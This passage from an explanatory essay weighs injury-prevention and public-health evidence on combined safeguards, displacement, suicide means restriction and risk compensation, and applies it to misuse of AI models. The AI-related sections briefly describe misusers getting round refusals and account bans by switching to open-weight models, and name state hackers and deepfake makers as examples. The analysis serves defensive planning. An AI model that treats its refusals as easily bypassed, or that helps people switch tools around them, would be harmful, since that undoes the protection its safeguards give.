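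The main results, published in 2024, cover July 2021 to June 2022. There were 47.2 opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 adults in the communities with the program and 51.7 in the others. After adjustment, the ratio of the two rates was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.09. This interval rules out the 40 percent reduction the study had aimed for, but it is compatible with a reduction of 10 or 20 percent, which would still have saved many lives.

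Many of the measures in the package started late. *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths* reports that the communities selected 806 measures and put 615 of them into practice, but only 235, or 29 percent of those selected, were under way when the year of measurement began. Some measures also need time to take effect.

The study also coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which closed or restricted many of the services that the coalitions relied on. The opioid crisis was also changing. *Engaging Communities to Address the Opioid Crisis in Ohio* describes its shift from prescription pills to heroin and then to fentanyl. This shift reduced the share of deaths that safer prescribing could prevent and made naloxone and treatment more important.

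These explanations are all plausible, but they do not show that the package would have worked under better conditions. The study had only two groups, so it also can't show whether one of the five types of measure saved lives while others contributed nothing.

### Suicide and drunk driving

Suicide prevention programs often work at several levels, for example by training family doctors to recognize depression, running public campaigns and following up with people who have attempted suicide. A 2020 meta-analysis by Hofstra and colleagues found that programs working at more levels tended to have larger effects. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for combined measures, but the analysis compares different programs in different places, and those with more levels may also have had more money, better staff or more local support.

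A large Japanese study is less encouraging. *Effectiveness of a Multimodal Community Intervention Program to Prevent Suicide* compared rural areas that had a combined program with similar areas that continued their usual prevention work. The areas had 631,133 residents in total, and the program ran for three and a half years from July 2006. The combined rate of suicides and attempts serious enough to need emergency critical care was 7 percent lower with the program.

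Among men, the rate was 23 percent lower (ratio 0.77, 0.59 to 0.998). This result is barely significant, and one like it may easily arise by chance when researchers examine several groups. The study was also not randomized, so the areas may have differed in other ways. *Preventing suicidal behaviours with a multilevel intervention* describes the Japanese results as mixed and reports that no effect had been visible after two years.

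Economic studies are more positive. A June 2026 review, *Economic evaluations of preventive interventions for self-harm and suicide*, found that multilevel programs were mostly cost-effective over ten years or more. One American program for young people returned an estimated $4.50 for every dollar spent, but similar programs for distressed young people in Australia were not cost-effective. Results over such long periods depend on projections. These results show that a small effect may be worth paying for, but they are not separate evidence that the programs prevent suicides.

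Programs against drunk driving have combined police checks, training for people who serve alcohol, and publicity. Harold Holder and colleagues studied three communities in the United States that adopted such a program and also limited alcohol sales, and compared them with three similar communities that did not. They reported in 2000 that, relative to the comparison communities, nighttime crashes with injuries fell by 10 percent and crashes in which the driver had been drinking fell by 6 percent. With only six communities and no random assignment, local differences could account for some of the decline. The study also can't separate the effect of the police checks from that of the training.

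Publicity and enforcement could plausibly support each other, since drivers who hear about police checks may drink less even if the police never stop them. The history of seat belt laws, in which the two worked together, also suggests this. In a factorial trial, this effect would appear as an interaction ratio below 1.

### Changing what clinicians do

Many safeguards against AI misuse depend on professionals following a procedure, such as a call-back rule or a check on a customer who orders DNA. Research on changing clinicians' habits may therefore be a closer guide than research on falls. *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions* (Squires, Sullivan and colleagues, 2014) covers 25 reviews of attempts to get clinicians to follow good practice, for example by washing their hands or prescribing fewer antibiotics. The measures included training, reminders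 and feedback on performance.

Two of the reviews tested statistically whether programs with more components had larger effects, and neither found a relationship. The larger test used 208 studies of programs with one to seven components. Eight reviews compared combined programs directly with single measures. Combined programs generally did better in four of them, had mixed results in three and generally did no better in one. Squires and colleagues conclude that there is no compelling evidence that combined programs work better, contrary to what earlier reviews had claimed.

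Extra components may still be useful. People may choose larger packages for habits that are harder to change, which would make those packages look less effective than they are. Much of the evidence also comes from counting how many studies favored each side, which gives small studies as much weight as large ones and ignores the size of the effect. Researchers also have no agreed way to count components, so some may count as a single measure what others count as a package.

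A review of computer reminders gives a better idea of what happens when measures overlap. Reminders alone improved care by a median of 5.7 percentage points compared with usual care. When clinicians already had other measures, adding reminders improved care by only 1.9 points. That figure covers only what the reminders added, and the whole package may have achieved more than 5.7 points. The difference therefore doesn't show that single measures work better than combined ones, although Squires and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. The figures suggest that a measure adds less when others are already in place, but they come from different studies, and other differences between those studies could contribute.

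### Dose, fit and passive measures

Delivery problems explain part of why packages disappoint, but a measure can also show little effect because too few people receive it. In Day's trial, 547 people were in the groups with eyesight care. Only 26 received new glasses or surgery as a result, because most already saw well enough or were already getting help. With fewer than 5 percent treated, even an excellent treatment would have had little effect on the total number of falls. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether better eyesight prevents falls.

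The effect of exercise depends on people continuing with it. In PreFIT, the exercise group had 21 percent fewer falls than the booklet group between the fourth and eighth months (ratio 0.79, interval 0.64 to 0.96), but no fewer after that. The researchers examined four periods, so this result could be due to chance, but it matches other evidence. Jenkins's *Strategies to prevent falls in aged care facilities* describes another Cochrane review, of 104 trials with 68,964 participants, which concluded that exercise in care homes probably reduces falls, but only if residents keep it up.

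An intervention can work without a high dose. People in Day's trial did their home exercises about twice a week instead of every day, and still fell less often. But the dose can be too low, as with the phishing lessons that hospital employees rarely finished. Getting people to finish the existing lessons in such a program would do more good than adding another.

The Cochrane comparisons with usual care give some support for tailoring a package to each person's risks, but the large trials show how tailoring can go wrong. In PreFIT, 762 people accepted the tailored program, but staff referred only 299 of them to exercise, and 203 went. In the exercise group, all 697 people who accepted were offered the exercises. Tailoring thus kept many people from the component with the best evidence. Staff also referred 459 people for a medicine review, but prescriptions for drugs that can cause falls did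 not change during the trial.

STRIDE let patients choose which risks to work on, so their plans reflected what they were willing to do as well as what might help them. The researchers list this as one of the likely reasons the effect was weak.

| Risk factor | Patients who had it | Share who agreed to address it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor strength, walking or balance | 2,354 | 91% |
| Hazards at home | 680 | 50% |
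| Medicines that increase the risk of falling | 819 | 29% |

Even patients who agreed did not necessarily follow through. Bhasin and colleagues note that the trial paid for no additional services, so patients had to find transport and sometimes pay part of the cost, and nobody routinely checked whether they were exercising. A package that addresses a person's risks can still be too expensive or hard to fit into their daily life. For the same reason, Squires and colleagues recommend finding out what stops people from acting before choosing how many components to use. For example, more training will not help employees who skip call-backs because the finance director never answers the phone.

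Passive measures avoid most of these problems, but these trials provide little evidence for them because most of the packages relied on exercise, advice or treatment. In Day's trial, the largely passive changes to people's homes had no significant effect, but the changes were also modest. The average number of hazards fell from 10.2 to 7.4 in homes due for changes and from 9.1 to 7.9 in the others, so the program removed fewer than two extra hazards per home. Seat belts and air bags remain better evidence that an active and a passive measure can work well together.

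## Does injury evidence apply to deliberate misuse?

Much of the evidence in injury prevention concerns hazards that do not react to safeguards, such as a roadside tree behind a guardrail. But if a provider closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster may open another, switch to an open-weight model or call a different victim.

The argument for applying injury evidence to misuse has three premises:

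1. A harm reaches its victim in steps, and a safeguard can interrupt it at any step.
2. Safeguards of this kind have reduced injuries.
3. The source of the harm does not adapt to the safeguard.

If all three hold, similar safeguards should reduce misuse too. The Binance theft fits the first premise, since it depended on a false job offer, a malicious file, a hijacked computer and stolen credentials. The second is true of seat belts and air bags, though less so of training and advice. The third is false as it stands, because misusers make choices. The conclusion can still survive if they adapt only partly:

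net harm prevented = harm blocked × (1 − share replaced × relative damage)

The share replaced is the proportion of blocked attempts that misusers carry out some other way. Criminologists call this displacement, and suicide researchers call it substitution. Relative damage is the harm a replacement does divided by the harm the blocked attempt would have done. Suppose a bank blocks £100,000 of fraud, and fraudsters replace half of the blocked attempts with others that bring in 80 percent as much. The net saving is £60,000. If they replaced every attempt with an equally profitable one, the saving would be zero, and if those replacements were more profitable, the safeguard would increase total losses.

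### Metal detectors and hijackings

Terrorism provides some of the strongest evidence that attackers adapt. Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors from January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. Using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler (1993) found that the detectors reduced hijackings and attacks involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

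In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) note that kidnappings, the replacement for hijackings, also caused more casualties in the 1970s. In the formula, the share replaced would be about 1 and the relative damage more than 1. These values may overstate the effect of the detectors, since kidnappings could have increased for other reasons in those years. The data also leave out crimes with no political aim, so they provide no evidence about people who hijacked planes only for ransom.

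Attackers later found ways around the detectors. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, and some hijackers used plastic guns. On flights from the US East Coast, people who wanted to reach Cuba threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid that they said was flammable. Stronger security at US embassies similarly resulted in fewer attacks on the grounds but more on diplomats outside them.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler distinguish defenses like these from measures against the attackers. Guarding one target can push an attack towards another, whereas arresting the attackers protects every target they might have chosen. But measures against attackers can provoke retaliation. After the US air raid on Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months and took about a year to return to their earlier level.

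### Ordinary crime

Most criminals seem to adapt much less than terrorist groups. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit in particular situations, such as better locks or lighting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the evaluations contained 572 checks for side effects, of which 26 percent found that crime had moved and 27 percent found that the benefits had spread to places or targets the measure did not cover. Benefits can spread because offenders do not know exactly where a measure ends.

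In the 13 studies where the reviewers could compare the two effects, crime that moved to nearby places usually caused a smaller increase there than the reduction in the protected area. Systematic reviews from 2011 and 2012 reached similar conclusions about police operations in particular places and about physical security.

These findings are less reassuring for AI misuse than they look. Almost half of the checks were for crime in nearby places, which has no close equivalent online. Only 49 of the 572 were for a change of tactics, the closest parallel to switching models, and 22 percent of those found one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that researchers may miss offenders who switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

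In a more relevant case, new identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced check fraud, with no sign that the fraudsters had moved to a range of other crimes.

### Websites that sell attacks

Researchers have also measured adaptation online. For a few dollars a month, "booter" websites let people with little technical skill flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it fails. In December 2022, police in several countries seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. They seized another 13 addresses in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed both operations in *Assessing the Aftermath*.

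More than half of the sites from the first operation came back, typically within a day, and all of those from the second came back, typically within two days. Some operators had probably prepared for this. After a similar operation in 2018, one booter moved within three days to an unused address registered six months earlier, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019).

But customers were slower to follow. The new addresses had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones, even though the sites looked much the same. The first operation reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but the effect lasted six weeks at most, and the second made little difference. User discussions suggest that the operations made users feel less safe and led some operators to quit, so the operations may have had a longer-term effect that attack counts did not capture.

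A cheaper measure had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that using one is a crime. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Police believe many booter users are minors, and many users wrongly think booters are legal.

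### Access to means of suicide

Researchers have tested whether people denied one means switch to another more thoroughly in suicide prevention than in any other field. Restricting access to a means of suicide protects people whom no service has reached, whereas multilevel programs that train doctors and run campaigns do not.

From 1958, British suppliers gradually removed the poisonous carbon monoxide from household gas. Between 1962–63 and 1970–71, suicides by gas in England and Wales fell by more than 80 percent and the overall suicide rate fell by a third, according to Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*. Based on their figures, the rise in suicides by other methods offset only about 8 percent of the fall in gas suicides.

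Other countries had different results. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared between 1962 and 1973, but the overall suicide rate rose by 31 percent. Suicides by other methods increased by about two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell, so something other than substitution must have caused most of that increase. Similarly, across 29 restrictions on poisons, Lim and colleagues found that suicides by other methods did not tend to rise more where suicides by the restricted poison fell most.

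This comparison does not adjust for earlier trends, so it cannot rule out substitution in a particular country. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of 20 reviews, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) still conclude that some people switched methods after the change in household gas. They rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality.

Sri Lanka phased out three highly toxic pesticides between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015, pesticide suicides fell by about half and all suicides by 21 percent. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* found some substitution, but it was far smaller than the fall in pesticide deaths. Some people switched to similar products. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* found that two insecticides accounted for 56 percent of pesticide suicides in one rural area in 2011–16, compared with 7 percent in an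 earlier hospital study. That study and the earlier one covered different groups of patients, so the true shift may have been smaller. *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* found no offsetting rise in deaths from other kinds of poisoning in national hospital data up to 2019.

Barriers at bridges have greatly reduced suicides at the protected sites, but estimates of their effect on nearby sites have changed. An earlier analysis cited by Lim and colleagues found 86 percent fewer deaths at sites with barriers, 44 percent more at other sites and 28 percent fewer overall. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* pooled more studies and found an 84 percent reduction at bridges and almost no change nearby (ratio 1.01, 0.85 to 1.20).

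*Suicide epidemics* examined the reverse case, three periods in which a new suicide method became common in England and Wales or Taiwan. Overall suicide rates generally rose, so the new method did not simply replace older ones. If AI models give people a new and easier way to cause harm, some of that harm probably would not have happened otherwise.

### What decides whether people switch

*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* gives two reasons why substitution is limited: suicidal crises are usually short, and many people prefer one method. A delay can therefore save a life even if other methods are available. Terrorist groups can plan for months and pursue a political aim by several routes, so a delay hinders them much less.

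Crime research suggests that whether people switch to an alternative also depends on how hard the alternative is. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to switch than opportunists, especially if a similar target is nearby and they already have the skills. When a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Switching therefore depends mostly on how strongly people want the result, how much effort and risk the next-best route involves, and whether the wish lasts long enough for them to take it.

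People who act for money will switch tools when the expected profit exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose a fraud business spends £2,000 to set up a new voice tool and makes an average profit of £20 per call, so it recovers the cost after 100 calls. If payment holds cut the profit to £2 per call, it needs 1,000 calls. Protecting payments reduces the profit from every tool the business might use, while blocking one tool adds only a one-time switching cost.

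### When protected people take more risks

Potential victims can adapt too. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully. Peltzman estimated that the 1966 US car safety rules made crashes less deadly but more frequent, so the number of drivers killed did not change. This is the strong form of risk compensation, in which people's behavior cancels the whole benefit of a safety measure.

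Later research supports at most a weaker form of the theory. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the safety devices far outweighed it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for the theory.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended Cohen and Einav's data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9 percent. If belted drivers had become more reckless, pedestrian and cyclist deaths should have risen, but the main analyses show no increase. A few alternative analyses do show one, including some that give more weight to populous states, so a small effect remains possible.

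Peltzman has called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but still defends the general theory, in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. The remaining dispute is about the size of the effect in each case. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* similarly found that people stood closer together when masks were worn during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that this offset the protection only partly at best.

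Britain's refund rule is the closest test so far for AI misuse, and its evaluation found no sign that bank customers had become less careful. Labels on synthetic media might be riskier, because if a platform labels only some fakes, viewers may trust the unlabeled ones more.

### A teenager, a fraud business and a state hacking group

These findings suggest that the same safeguard will have very different effects on different misusers.

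| | Impulsive teenager with an image tool | Fraud business | State hacking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | A joke, curiosity or a grudge | Regular income | A government's orders |
| Cost of switching | High compared with the reward | Worth paying if profits last | Small compared with the budget |
| Impulsiveness | High | Low | Very low |
| Closest evidence | Access to means, casual crime | Crime for money, booter operators | Terrorist groups |
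| Likely response to a blocked route | Often gives up | Switches while it still pays | Switches after a delay |

A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may lose interest if the first tool refuses. Refusals, app store removals and a plain warning that the image is illegal could therefore work well, even though each is easy to get around. The British advertisements about booters are encouraging because they reached people as they were looking for a tool. However, activity on other sites rose after MrDeepfakes closed, which suggests that not everyone who makes these images acts on impulse.

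A fraud business is more like a booter operator than a booter customer. It will replace a closed account within days and spread the cost over many victims. Defenses do better if they protect something every version of the fraud needs, usually the payment. Even then, some fraud may move to less protected payments, as seems to have happened under Britain's refund rule.

Planners should assume that a state hacking group will follow almost every blocked attempt with another. The group that used Claude to target about 30 organizations could move to another model, and the Binance hackers approached a second engineer after losing access to the first one's computer. Refusals and account bans can still delay such a group and force it to use worse tools. Dividing networks and fixing software flaws help more because they work against several routes of attack. But the group may respond to a well-protected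 company by attacking a weaker one, as when diplomats became easier targets than their embassies.

How well a safeguard's test results predict real protection also depends on who took part in the test. A trial with ordinary users could overestimate protection against professionals, and a contest with expert attackers could underestimate protection against teenagers. Results may also go out of date, as they did for metal detectors once hijackers stopped carrying metal guns.

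### What open-weight models do to substitution

An open-weight model makes switching easier because nobody can close the misuser's account. If it can do the same job as the closed model, a refusal by the closed model mainly stops people who lack the patience or skill to use the open one. This is already the case for fabricated images. Nudify apps put an open model behind a simple button, so even those people can use it. Action against the apps can restore some of the delay they removed.

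When only the strongest closed models have an ability, the replacement is worse, so the relative damage in the formula is lower. A misuser may have to accept a less convincing voice or a program that finds fewer software flaws. This advantage lasts only until open models catch up.

Lim and colleagues' comparison of two gas measures shows why older AI models matter. Suppliers could make household gas safer for almost everyone within a few years. Rules for cleaner car exhaust applied only to new cars, so the older, more dangerous ones stayed on the road, and the results were less consistent. A law on new AI models would have the same limitation, and time would do less to fix it because downloaded models don't wear out as cars do.

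Pesticide bans also reduced suicides more consistently than licenses that restricted purchases to people in certain occupations. That slightly favors withholding a dangerous ability over giving it to vetted users, but the comparison is weak. Most of the licensing rules were decades older than the bans, and some of the studies recorded very few deaths. Vetted use of a model on a company's own servers is also easier to monitor than pesticide use on a farm.

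### Harms too rare for trials

Nobody can run a trial to find out whether a safeguard prevents engineered epidemics, and waiting for the statistics would not work either. If the chance of such an epidemic were 1 percent a year, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. If a safeguard halved the yearly risk, the chance of seeing none would be about 86 percent. Thirty years without one would therefore be likely with or without the safeguard.

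Counts of smaller events can also mislead. The four hijackings of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and no average of death tolls from earlier hijackings would have predicted that.

Planners can instead test the steps that such an attack would need. Experts can place disguised test orders with DNA suppliers and record how many get through. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model and compare how well the two groups do on harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Suppliers and AI providers can also share reports of suspicious orders and requests, though these reports will miss anyone who avoided detection.

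Each test covers only part of the path from a misuser's first request to an epidemic. Estimating the whole risk requires combining the results, and the estimate will depend heavily on whether the safeguards fail together. Volunteers with a few weeks and a fixed task also may not represent a determined misuser with years to prepare very well.

Evidence from natural outbreaks applies more directly to the later phases. Once a pathogen is spreading, a hospital needs masks whether or not someone released it on purpose. But the misuser may have chosen the pathogen with existing treatments in mind, so vaccines and drugs that worked in earlier outbreaks may be less effective. Exercises, such as the one for a sarin attack, can reveal missing equipment or confused lines of command, but not how many lives a better plan would save.

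Some decisions do not require an estimate of the yearly risk. If two safeguards cost the same, and one removes 20 percent of the risk of an engineered epidemic while the other removes 10 percent, the first is better whether the yearly risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. A planner does need the estimate to choose between preventing epidemics and preventing fraud. Experts may disagree about it by a factor of a hundred or more, and then the choice depends largely on how much weight the planner gives to the worst outcomes.

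Substitution is probably less of a problem for these harms than for hijackings. Someone who cannot make a pathogen may turn to another weapon, but few alternatives could kill as many people. If every blocked attempt led to an attack that did a hundredth of the damage, the safeguard would still prevent 99 percent of the harm.

### Blame and justice

Injury prevention succeeded partly by paying less attention to fault. The Population Reference Bureau (1998) describes a shift from trying to change people's behavior to making products and surroundings safer. It contrasts this approach with the common belief that people are to blame for their own injuries.

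That shift is good for victims of misuse because it encourages a bank to ask why its systems let a payment through rather than why the customer believed the caller. But it could also take blame off the misuser. Calling a fraudster a vector puts them in the same category as a mosquito, which has done nothing wrong. A pupil whose classmate made a sexual image of them may want the school to say that the classmate wronged them, even if a better image filter would protect more pupils.

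Defenders of the public health approach can answer that it was never meant to replace the courts. In 1985 the US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, argued that intentional injury should not be left to criminal justice alone. The matrix can include prosecution and compensation, and seat belt laws show that public health can rely on police and fines. Focusing only on the guilty person can also understate a company's responsibility. For example, the people xAI called "adversarial users" had often made only a simple request.

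This answer is right about the matrix but incomplete about how planners choose measures from it. None of Runyan's seven criteria covers whether the person responsible is held accountable for the harm. A prosecution that deters nobody would score badly on effectiveness, although the victim may have a strong claim to it. Planners could add accountability as an eighth criterion, or treat prosecution as something victims are owed whether or not it prevents further harm.

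Punishment must also be just, however many harms it prevents. A very harsh sentence for one 15-year-old might deter thousands of others from making similar images, but it would still be wrong if it were far out of proportion to what that child did.
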